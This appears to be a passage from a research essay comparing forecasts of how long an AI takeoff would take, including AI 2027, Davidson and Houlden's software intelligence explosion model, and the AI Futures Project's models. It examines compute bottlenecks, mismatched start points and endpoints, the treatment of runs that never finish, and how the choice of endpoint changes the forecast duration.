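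Evidence from Anthropic suggests that software's share of progress has been more than half. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

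The main result would be more likely if software accounted for a larger share of recent progress. If that share were three quarters, a fourfold speed-up would be enough to fit three years of progress into one, and the probability in the constant-speed calculation would rise from 60% to 75%.

But faster algorithmic progress also means that fewer years of progress remain before the ceiling. At 1.4 OOMs a year, ten years of progress would require 14 OOMs of improvement, and only the top fifth of Davidson and Houlden's range leaves that much room. The ceiling would be even closer if ASARA needed much less training compute than they assumed. With 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the gap between ASARA and human learning would shrink from 4 OOMs to 2. The new evidence therefore makes three years of progress in one year look more likely, but its effect on the chance of ten years of progress in one year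 is unclear.

Kaplan also published a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it would be a poor basis for counting years of progress as Davidson and Houlden define them, because they include improvements from later stages of training.

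### Gains that depend on scale

Some of what looks like software progress may depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design makes a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and one of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A researcher comparing the old and new designs at the larger size would record a fourfold gain, but a company whose compute had stayed at the smaller size would have gained only 10%. Estimates from a period of growing compute can therefore exaggerate how fast software would improve once compute stopped growing.

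Davidson thinks the exaggeration is small in AI companies' own figures, because the companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it grows only about 1.4-fold in three months, so a company would be comparing algorithms at nearly the same scale. He is guessing about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

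His conclusion does not apply directly to the 2025 model. Its estimate of r comes from published research on computer vision and was already cut from 3 to 1.7 to allow for this problem. Better data from companies could show whether that cut was too large.

### A baseline that moves

Davidson and Houlden took the pace of progress in 2020–2024 as normal, but that may be out of date. METR's estimate suggests that AI may already have helped double the speed of progress at Anthropic. Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause.

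If that is right, one year at Anthropic's 2026 pace brings about as much progress as two of Davidson and Houlden's years. A forecast of "three years of progress in one year" would then mean six of their years if the forecaster used 2026 as the baseline. The size of the speed-up from ASARA also depends on the baseline. An eightfold speed-up over the 2020–2024 pace would be a smaller jump for a company that was already working faster than it did then.

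### Whether compute would stop the explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI could improve its own software very far without more hardware. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need compute. Among the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each three- to fourfold a year. They also note that better programming tools have automated much of the work of research without dramatically accelerating science.

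The disagreement turns on how easily labour can replace compute. The standard production function that Erdil and Besiroglu applied to the economy can describe this too:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour and α is the weight on compute, which differs from the α in Davidson and Houlden's equations. A negative ρ again means that compute is a bottleneck and sets a maximum pace. With K fixed at 1, that maximum is α^(1/ρ). Davidson and Houlden's model corresponds to ρ = 0, which has no maximum.

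Epoch AI has no estimate of ρ for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use one from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They say this value is enough to end an explosion before efficiency has improved by one order of magnitude. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied that he could not tell how they had arrived at that figure, but he calculated the maximum speeds with equal weights on labour and compute.

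| ρ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

If the maximum speed-up were 6, the forecast's median initial speed-up of 8 would be impossible. Three years of progress in one year requires an average speed-up of 6, so software would also have to improve at its maximum speed for the whole year.

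Forethought gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, which is weak evidence about the effect of workers becoming smarter and thinking faster. Over longer periods, economists find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around the input they have most of.

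Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and efficiency does not increase their number. Davidson responds that the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute over the previous ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

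He argues most directly that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible, because with unlimited and extremely capable researchers, a company could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of its software. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would do little to limit progress until AI labour had grown by about 5 OOMs. This estimate rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, so it is not much firmer than the one from manufacturing. The equal weights are also an assumption. With a weight of 0.3 on compute instead of 0.5, a ρ of −0.4 would allow a maximum speed-up of 20 instead of 6.

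The two sides disagree more about speed than about acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, progress stops accelerating after about 15 doublings of software, or a little over 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency. Erdil and Barnett expect acceleration to stop before 1 OOM. Most of the forecast's three years of progress comes from a high initial speed that then persists, so the forecast depends heavily on the maximum speed. The acceleration already reported at Anthropic cannot settle the disagreement, because the pace could double with a maximum speed of either 6 or 32, and Anthropic's compute was not fixed.

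Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance, after allowing for bottlenecks, that effective compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, that is five years of progress. Davidson and Houlden's model gives a probability of 57% for three years of progress and 18% for ten, so its probability for five must lie between the two.

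## Matching start points, compute and probabilities before comparing

Two takeoff forecasts can share an endpoint and still give different durations, because they start at different events, assume different amounts of compute or report different statistics. The AI Futures Project faced this problem when it replaced its AI 2027 forecast with a new model in December 2025. Both forecasts end at ASI. The old one had a median of about one year, which means about a 50% chance of a takeoff within a year. With Lifland's parameters, the new model gives a 26% chance of reaching ASI in under a year, an apparent fall of 24 percentage points.

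But the old forecast counts from the superhuman coder (SC), while the 26% counts from the automated coder (AC), which is easier to reach. The AI Futures Project therefore also ran the new model from SC to ASI, and found a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. On a matched start point the fall is only 12 points, so about half of the apparent change came from moving the start. The split is approximate because the old median was nearer to 13 months than to 12. (By coincidence, 38% is also the share of simulations in which better research taste alone makes progress accelerate.)

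The project used Lifland's parameters for both models, then looked for the causes of the remaining difference. It attributed the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. It also found that growing compute made both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. One mismatch remains because the project changed its definition of ASI between the two models.

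### Where each forecast starts

| Start point | Work the AI must be able to do | Required amount and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks (Davidson) | A fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, by value | Enough to replace everyone doing them |
| AC (AI Futures Model) | All coding at an AI company | Matches the company's human coders working without AI |
| SC (AI 2027) | All coding, as well as the best coder | 30 agents per researcher, each 30 times as fast |
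| ASARA (Davidson and Houlden) | All AI research, as well as the current staff | 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as top experts | Enough to do any 10% of US remote jobs on half of the country's AI compute |

AC and SC both have to run on 5% of the company's compute, but an SC has to do far more work with it. At a company with 1,000 researchers, an SC means 30,000 agents that each finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best coder, which equals the work of 900,000 such coders. An AC only has to replace the coders the company already has.

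In the December model, the median date for AC with Lifland's parameters was late 2030. When the AI Futures Project set every input to its median, SC arrived in December 2031. The gap of about a year is about as long as the whole takeoff in AI 2027, but it is only a rough guide because the first date is a median over many simulations and the second comes from a single run with median inputs.

ASARA belongs between SC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It has to choose experiments and interpret the results, which an SC doesn't have to do. But each copy only has to be as good as the person it replaces, while a SAR, as defined in April 2025, has to match the company's best researcher with the same number of copies and the same speed. An ASARA might code less well than the company's best coder, so it may not surpass an SC in every respect.

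Estimates of how much each system speeds up AI research are consistent with placing ASARA between SC and SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an SC to make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast as humans alone would, and a SAR 25 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's median for ASARA is 8, about 30% of the way from 5 to 25 on a logarithmic scale, though their range of 2 to 32 extends past both figures. In AI 2027, the step from SC to SAR takes about four months, so measuring that takeoff from ASARA instead of SC would shorten it by less than that.

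Davidson's 20% mark has no fixed place in this sequence because it covers the whole economy. A company could build an AC while AI was still unable to do a fifth of the work elsewhere, or long after AI had passed that point. "AGI" is the least reliable label for a start point. The AI Futures Project uses it in its charts to mean TED-AI, which matches top experts, while Genewein and colleagues use it to mean a system that roughly matches the median human.

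### Whether compute keeps growing

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a fixed supply of hardware, with no training run larger than the one that produced the SC. Davidson and Houlden also held compute constant after ASARA. Compute grows in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model, which shortens takeoff if all else is equal.

A model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how large the effect could be. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles every six months and AI research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. At any given level of AI capability, the speed of research therefore doubles every 12 months. If takeoff lasts T months while compute grows, the same progress with compute fixed at its starting level would take

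(e^(γT) − 1) ÷ γ months, where γ = ln 2 ÷ 12.

The formula holds however strongly better AI speeds up research, because that effect is the same at each capability level in both cases.

| Takeoff with growing compute | Same takeoff with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 17 months |
| 18 months | 32 months |
| 36 months | 121 months |

Growing compute hardly matters if takeoff takes six months, but a takeoff that takes three years with growing compute would take ten without it. This fits the AI Futures Project's finding that adding compute growth made very slow takeoffs less likely. Reversing the formula would cut AI 2027's 13 months to about 10 if compute grew at Gan's rate. These conversions are only illustrative, because Gan assumed both the growth rate and the effect of compute on research. The difference would be smaller for a company that depended less on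 compute.

Forecasters who assume that compute grows may also disagree about how fast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he expects growth to slow considerably in the 2030s, so in his view compute would grow faster during a takeoff that begins in 2028 than during one that begins in 2038. The AI Futures Project thinks its model underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production.

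### What each forecast takes for granted

AI 2027's takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027 because that is when it arrives in the scenario. That date was earlier than the medians Kokotajlo (2028) and Lifland (2030) held for SC at the time.

This assumption could affect the duration as well as the dates. In the December model, 17% of all simulations have a feedback loop from research taste at least as strong as the one in AI 2027, compared with 35% of those that reach SC in 2027. The AI Futures Project explains that some inputs speed up research both before and after SC, and that it assumed a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Comparing AI 2027's one-year duration with a median over all possible start dates therefore makes the two models look further apart than they are.

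Kokotajlo is unsure whether early takeoffs would be faster. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated far more compute by the time AI reached the starting point.

Government action is another condition to match. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. A change between its earlier and later forecasts may therefore come partly from clarifying what was being forecast. If governments restrict AI development, a longer takeoff would not show that the later forecasts were wrong.

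### Runs that never arrive

Davidson's percentiles cover only simulations in which AI can do every task by 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also included slower runs. Their 80% interval for ASI ends at the 90th percentile, which falls after 2100, so at least 10% of their runs had not reached ASI by 2100.

Those runs are slow because the last step, from SIAR to ASI, can require a huge amount of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this step would take human researchers 95 years at the median, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They expected an ASI to speed up research 2,000-fold, but even at that speed, a million years of human research would take 500 years.

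Leaving out the slowest runs changes the upper percentiles most. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had dropped the slowest 10%, their new median would be the old 45th percentile, probably a small change. Their new 90th percentile would be the old 81st.

The median can shift more if many runs fail. Suppose one in five of Davidson's simulated takeoffs had begun but never reached 100%, and he had counted them. The median would then rise from 2.9 years to about four, based on interpolation between his published percentiles. The 80th percentile, now 7.6 years, would have no finite value.

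Means are even less useful here. If nine runs take two years and the tenth never ends, the median is two years but the mean is infinite. Stopping the tenth run after 70 years would make the mean 8.8 years, and deleting it would make the mean two years. It is safer to compare the chance that takeoff finishes within one year or three, counting runs that never finish as missing the deadline.

### Medians, scenarios and personal views

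AI 2027 gives two durations for the interval between the superhuman coder (SC) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the scenario, SC arrives in March 2027 and ASI in December 2027, nine months later. In the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland give April 2028 as the median date for ASI, 13 months after SC. The two durations can differ because a scenario describes one particular course of events, and those events need not all fall on their median dates.

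Many readers missed this distinction. Lifland told AXRP that some had focused on 2027 exactly or were annoyed that it was not the authors' median. Journalists also attributed to Kokotajlo model results that used Lifland's parameters, although text beside the graphs on the website identified the parameters as Lifland's. Lifland also distinguished Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, which had moved to 2030, from the most likely date, which was still around 2028 or 2029. The median is later because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely date than before it.

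A forecaster's own view can also differ substantially from their model's output. The December model gives a 43% chance of going from AC to ASI in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, partly because he expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs less compute. His 17-point adjustment is larger than the 12-point change that remained when the project matched the start points of its two models. Comparing his 60% with another forecaster's unadjusted simulations would therefore mix a difference between models with Lifland's judgement about what the December model omits.

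Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published the rule he used for his adjustments. According to the AI Futures Project, he capped each simulated takeoff from AC to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. This halves the model's chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three quarters. His upper percentiles therefore depend heavily on caps he chose by judgement.

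### How an example became an 18-month takeoff

Researchers sometimes reuse a duration without its original context. Gan examines how long two rival countries could maintain an agreement to pause AI development. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to catch up. Gan sets the time from AC to TED-AI at 18 months, citing the AI Futures Project.

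The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post about regulation. The post describes independent assessors who would estimate the risk from each AI company, and supposes "for the sake of example" that they put the time from AC to TED-AI at 1.5 years. The project did not present this as its own forecast, and stressed that it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

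Gan calls the 18-month figure a scenario target and also tests a 36-month takeoff. In the main example, the two countries can maintain the agreement until month 18.9 of the pause with an 18-month takeoff and until month 19.1 with a 36-month one, so this result hardly depends on the 18-month assumption. The estimated risk depends on it much more. If both countries pause for 36 months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2.3% with the shorter takeoff and 10.3% with the longer one.

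Gan's 36-month slow case is not especially slow by the AI Futures Project's standards. According to the paper, the project's published forecasts for this interval in October 2026 had medians from 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Each forecast therefore gives at least a 10% chance of a takeoff longer than 3.6 years. Gan's 18 months is also hard to compare with AI 2027's one year because the two periods start and end at different milestones. Gan's starts earlier, at AC instead of SC, which could account for much of the extra time. It also ends earlier, at TED-AI instead of ASI, so its greater length would otherwise suggest a slower takeoff.

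### The forecasts in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. Because AC (the start point) and TED-AI (the later milestone) moved by similar amounts, the update gave little reason to expect a shorter takeoff.

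The main reason was faster progress on METR's time horizon, which measures the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. Kokotajlo now expected the time horizon to double every 4 months instead of 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one.

In August, the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding, and the other the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The forecast dates for AC moved slightly earlier, while the training delay added to the model made takeoff somewhat longer.

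The 2026 updates describe AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is essentially the December milestone reworded, because in both versions AI alone has to be at least as productive as the human coders would be without it.

| Forecast | Interval | Median | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, October 2026 | AC to TED-AI | 9 to 18 months | 90th: 3.6 to 15.5 years |
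| Lifland, in AXRP | AC to TED-AI | About 15 months | Not stated |
| Lifland, in AXRP | AC to ASI | About 2 years | 80th: about 10 years |

AXRP published its interview in August 2026, but Lifland's figures in it are probably older, because he gives 2032 as his median for AC, a date he had replaced in April. The October figures are therefore the better guide to the project's more recent views on the time from AC to TED-AI.

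On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An earlier date does not by itself imply a shorter takeoff. If AC arrived in 2027 and ASI two years later, Lifland's median duration would be right even though his median dates for both were years too late.

### A checklist

- Write down the event that starts each count. If the events differ, run one model from the other's start point, or estimate the time between them.
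- Check whether compute grows after the start, and how fast.
- Look for conditions such as an assumed start date, a cut-off year or the absence of government restrictions.
- Find out how each forecaster treated runs that never reach the endpoint, and compare the chances of finishing within a fixed period.
- Compare medians with medians, and a model's output with another model's output.
- Trace a borrowed figure to its first use, and check the date of the forecast as well as the date of publication.

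## How much the choice of endpoint changes the duration

A more distant endpoint can add many years to a takeoff that is slowing down, but only weeks to one that is speeding up. Which case applies depends on how long each step of progress takes compared with the one before.

### Adding up the doublings

The AI Futures Project describes takeoff as a series of doublings in the speed of AI research, and uses b for the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. If the first doubling takes a time d, the next takes db, the one after that db², and so on. The time for n doublings is

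T = d + db + db² + … + db^(n−1).

Multiplying both sides by b and subtracting the result from the original leaves T − bT = d − db^n, so

T = d(1 − b^n) ÷ (1 − b).

If b is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and T = nd.

The takeoff forecast in AI 2027 represented the returns to research with a number r, which gives b = 2^(1/r − 1). In one part of the model r was 2.77, so b was 0.64, and in another r was 1.56, so b was 0.78. The AI Futures Project rounds the median b to 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median b is 1.2 when only research taste improves. Davidson and Houlden's rule counts doublings of software instead, but their median r of 1.2 corresponds to a b of 0.89 at the start of takeoff.

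| b | Source | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lowest value possible in the December model | 2.00d | 2.00d |
| 0.64 | AI 2027, with r = 2.77 | 2.75d | 2.78d |
| 0.7 | Near AI 2027's median | 3.24d | 3.33d |
| 0.78 | AI 2027, with r = 1.56 | 4.17d | 4.51d |
| 0.89 | Davidson and Houlden's median, at the start | 6.3d | 8.3d |
| 1 | Steady doublings | 10d | 20d |
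| 1.2 | December model's median, research taste only | 26d | 187d |

Ten doublings make research about a thousand times as fast, and twenty make it about a million times as fast. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before (b = 0.7), reaching twenty doublings takes only 3% longer than reaching ten. At b = 1.2, it takes seven times as long. The choice of endpoint still matters when acceleration is mild, since the higher one takes about 30% longer to reach at b = 0.89.

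The endpoint can also matter in a rapidly accelerating takeoff if one forecaster stops counting early. If b is 0.7, three doublings take 2.19d, so a forecaster who counts 20 doublings gets a duration about 50% longer than one who counts three.

Unlike the endpoint, the start point affects the duration more when b is lower. In a takeoff of ten doublings with b at 0.7, leaving out the first doubling shortens the duration by 31%, while leaving out the last shortens it by about 1%. With b at 1.2, the first doubling accounts for only 4% of the time and the last for 20%. For two people who expect rapid acceleration, agreeing on the start point is therefore more important than agreeing on the endpoint.

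### What doubles and what the sum leaves out

The doublings are in AI R&D uplift, which is how many times as fast software research goes with AI as with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an uplift of 25 from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and 2,000 from artificial superintelligence (ASI), an 80-fold increase, or 6.3 doublings. Their median dates for the two milestones are nine months apart, so with b at 0.7, the first doubling would take about three months.

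The table shows how this interval changes if the endpoint is an uplift of 20,000 instead of 2,000. The first doubling takes three months in every row. The last row corrects for growing compute as in Gan's model, where research at a given level of AI capability doubles in speed every 12 months.

| Assumption | Months to an uplift of 2,000 | Months to an uplift of 20,000 | Extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
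| b = 0.7, fixed compute | 9.0 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| b = 1.2, fixed compute | 33 | 72 | 40 |
| b = 1.2, growing compute | 18 | 28 | 10 |

Growing compute removes three quarters of the extra time in the slow case. The sum of doublings therefore overstates the endpoint's effect in the December model, where compute grows and AI keeps getting better at coding. The AI Futures Project notes that both make takeoff faster in that model than in AI 2027 for the same b.

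The sum also leaves out the limits of intelligence. With b fixed at 0.7, research would become infinitely fast after 3.33d, which cannot happen. The AI Futures Project finds that these limits usually slow the approach to ASI only somewhat. They would slow progress more for an endpoint close to the limits, because b would rise as AI approached them.

Delays could make the choice of endpoint matter much sooner. If the first doubling took three months and b stayed at 0.7, the tenth would take less than four days and the twentieth about two and a half hours. A company could hardly train and test a new AI that quickly. If no doubling could take less than a month, ten doublings would take about 14 months and twenty about 24, so the more distant endpoint would take over 70% longer instead of 3%. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* gives another possible cause of delay, a limit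 on how much research even millions of virtual researchers could usefully do in parallel.

A single value of b also doesn't describe a whole forecast. With b at 0.7, no takeoff could last longer than 3.33d, yet in Kokotajlo and Lifland's slowest runs ASI arrives after 2100. The exact definition of ASI could change the length of takeoff in those runs by decades, though it hardly affects the median run.

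Finally, n and b must refer to the same quantity. In most simulations of METR's simpler model, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035, while research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold. That is 10 to 23 doublings of efficiency but only 8 to 12 of research output. Combining the number of efficiency doublings with a b for research speed would give a meaningless duration.

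### Five measures of takeoff in one model

Running one model with several pairs of start points and endpoints shows the effect of the definitions, because the forecaster's other assumptions stay the same. Davidson's *Monte Carlo analysis* includes five such pairs. The table gives the number of years between the two points in each pair.

| Start point and endpoint | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
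|---|---|---|---|
| AI can automate 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| AI can automate 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| "Powerful sub-AGI" to AGI | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| AI multiplies cognitive output by 2 to by 10 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| World output grows by 5% to by 20% a year | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The longest median duration is about twice the shortest. The inputs matter far more, since each measure's 90th percentile is 9 to 27 times its 10th. The median for a single measure can also vary between runs of the model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for automating the general economy, while the table gives 2.9. That 0.7-year difference is larger than the gap between 2.9 and the growth-based median of 2.4.

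AI research, which here covers both software and hardware, has the longest takeoff even though Davidson assumes that its tasks are easier to automate than those in the rest of the economy. Open Philanthropy explains in a note that AI may already have automated most research tasks by the time it can automate 20% of the economy. The resulting acceleration shortens the economy's takeoff, but much of it comes too late to shorten the takeoff in research.

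The median dates fit this explanation. AI reaches 20% of research tasks in late 2036, about a year and a half before it reaches 20% of tasks in the economy. It reaches 100% of each in 2042 and 2043, within five months of each other. Most of the difference between the two durations therefore comes from their start points, even though their endpoints sound just as different.

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* tests the effect of automation by switching it off. In a scenario with long timelines, takeoff without help from AI lasts 63.6 years in the economy and 56.8 in research. With automation, it lasts 15.7 years in the economy and 18.0 in research, so the economy's takeoff becomes the shorter of the two.

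The gap between the research and economy durations also depends on how hard AGI is to build. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median for research fell from 4.3 to 3.7 years and the median for the economy fell from 2.9 to 1.7. Research went from taking about one and a half times as long as the economy to more than twice as long. After adjusting for what the model omits, he estimates five years for research and three for the economy. He puts the 10th and 90th percentiles for research at 1 and 25 years.

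Takeoff has the shortest median duration when it is measured by cognitive output. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures this output by how many remote human workers would add the same value. Takeoff begins when people and AIs together produce twice as much as people would without AIs developed after 2020, and ends when they produce ten times as much. By Davidson's formulas for the effect of automation, doubling output requires AI to automate between 21% and 50% of tasks, and a tenfold increase requires between 54% and 90%. Takeoff can therefore end well before AI automates everything. Davidson likes this measure because it doesn't give special importance to an arbitrary level such as AGI, and because people and AIs produce more together than either would alone, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

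For economic growth, he chose 5% as a sign that something very unusual was happening and 20% as a rate at which people would struggle to keep up. The median time between the two is 2.4 years. Interpolating between his median growth rates at different dates gives a much longer time, roughly six years from 5% to 30%, and ending at 20% instead shortens that by less than a year. The 2.4 years is the better guide because it is the median of times measured within each simulation, whereas the median growth rates at different dates can come from different simulations.

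All five measures end at or before full automation, so they do not show how much time a superintelligent endpoint would add. Davidson also considered an endpoint at which the world can run ten billion AGIs, whose combined cognitive ability would significantly exceed humanity's. His model typically reaches this point less than two years after developers train the first AGI. In his best-guess scenario, this endpoint adds no time, because the world can already run about ten trillion AGIs when developers train the first one.

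### Moving thresholds on an abstract scale

To study the step from AGI to ASI, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, used a scale on which capability, x, is 0 today and 1 at the limit of the current approach to research. AGI is at 0.50 and ASI at 0.80, and each arrives when x first reaches its threshold. Burtsev calls both values illustrative. Capability grows according to

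dx/dt = r(1 − x)² × F,

where r is the basic speed of research and F is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The factor (1 − x)² makes progress harder as AI approaches the limit. If AI gives no help, F is 1 and the time to reach x is

T(x) = x ÷ [r(1 − x)].

Burtsev set r to 1/24 per year, so that without AI's help AGI would arrive after 24 years, in 2050. At that rate, ASI would arrive after 96 years, 72 years after AGI.

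In the other scenarios, F rises with the capability AI had half a year earlier. This delay is the assumed time before an improvement starts to help research. A number called the recursive gain sets how steeply F rises. The table's middle column gives Burtsev's results, and the other two columns come from solving the same equations with ASI at 0.70 or 0.90.

| Recursive gain | AGI to ASI at 0.70 | AGI to ASI at 0.80 | AGI to ASI at 0.90 |
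|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 years | 72 years | 192 years |
| 3 | 6.6 years | 11.8 years | 23 years |
| 15 | 0.3 years | 0.45 years | 0.6 years |

Moving the ASI threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 120 years if AI does not help with research, about 11 years with a gain of 3, and about two months with a gain of 15. As with the doublings, a higher endpoint adds less time the more AI speeds up its own development. But the move still makes the fastest takeoff about a third longer, which could matter to a government with only months to respond.

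Moving the AGI threshold has the opposite effect in relative terms. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.40 makes the interval 11% longer when AI gives no help but about 50% longer with a gain of 15, because much of the acceleration happens after AI passes 0.40.

These results show how much a duration can depend on the choice of endpoint, but not where any real definition of ASI belongs on the scale. No test would tell a researcher whether an AI was at 0.80 or 0.90, even though that step covers half the distance remaining between 0.80 and the limit. Burtsev also had no direct measurements for estimating the recursive gain, and describes the scenarios as conditional demonstrations rather than forecasts.

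Hardware can make the endpoint matter again even when software improves very quickly. In another version of the model, Burtsev assumed that ASI needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI and that the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If the supply is eight times what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it would take about ten years to reach the level ASI needs. This causes no delay with a gain of 3, because the software takes longer than ten years anyway. With a gain of 15, the passage from AGI to ASI would take ten years instead of half a year. An endpoint that needed ten times as much compute would add another nine years.

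### When one duration limits another

Some comparisons require neither b nor a position on a scale. Suppose a forecaster measures the time from one start point, s, to two endpoints, A and B, along the same path of AI progress. If reaching B implies having reached A, then T(A) ≤ T(B). Subtracting T(s) from both sides gives

T(A) − T(s) ≤ T(B) − T(s).

The time to A therefore cannot exceed the time to B. This holds in every simulation, so it also holds for the median and every other percentile, provided both times come from the same simulations.

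| A | B | Does reaching B imply having reached A? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | SAR, December 2025 | Yes, because a SAR must also qualify as an AC |
| SAR, December 2025 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), December 2025 | Yes, because a SIAR has better research taste on the same compute budget |
| TED-AI | ASI, December 2025 | Yes for ability, but only TED-AI has a stated limit on compute |
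| SIAR, December 2025 | ASI, December 2025 | Not strictly, because AI research could be among the 5% of remote jobs that an ASI may fail at |
| AI can automate all AI research | AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Yes, because AI research consists partly of cognitive tasks in the economy and Davidson counts only those |
| AGI | Enough compute to run ten billion AGIs, with AGI already trained | Yes |
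| 20% economic growth | 30% economic growth | Yes |
| 30% economic growth | ASI | No, and ASI could also come later |

Christiano's test does not meet the condition. It requires a four-year doubling of output to finish before a one-year doubling begins, and a sudden acceleration can produce the one-year doubling first. If output doubles in one year, it will usually have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year, but those four years don't satisfy the test because they include the one-year doubling.

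To compare endpoints, both durations have to start at the same point. Davidson's median is 4.3 years for AI research and 2.9 years for the economy. The research figure can be longer because its count starts earlier. If both counts started when AI could automate 20% of tasks in the economy, research could not take longer than the economy, because AI that can automate every cognitive task can also automate AI research.

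Leaving out simulations that never reach an endpoint can also make the rule appear to fail. Suppose AI reaches A after two, four and six years in three simulations, and reaches B after three years in the first but never in the other two. A forecaster who calculates each median from only the simulations that reach that endpoint would report four years for A and three for B. Counting the time to B as infinite in the other two simulations makes the median for B infinite, which puts it after A again.

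The rule can show that two forecasters disagree even when their forecasts end at different events. The FutureSearch forecasters' medians add up to about a year and a half from the superhuman coder (SC) to SIAR, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 13 months from SC to ASI. In the April 2025 definitions, an ASI leads at every cognitive task, including AI research. If it is also fast and cheap enough to qualify as a SIAR, reaching ASI must take at least as long as reaching SIAR. Adding medians gives only a rough total, but it suggests that the FutureSearch forecasters expected a slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, however far they thought ASI was beyond SIAR.

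## Converting effective compute into a lead over human experts

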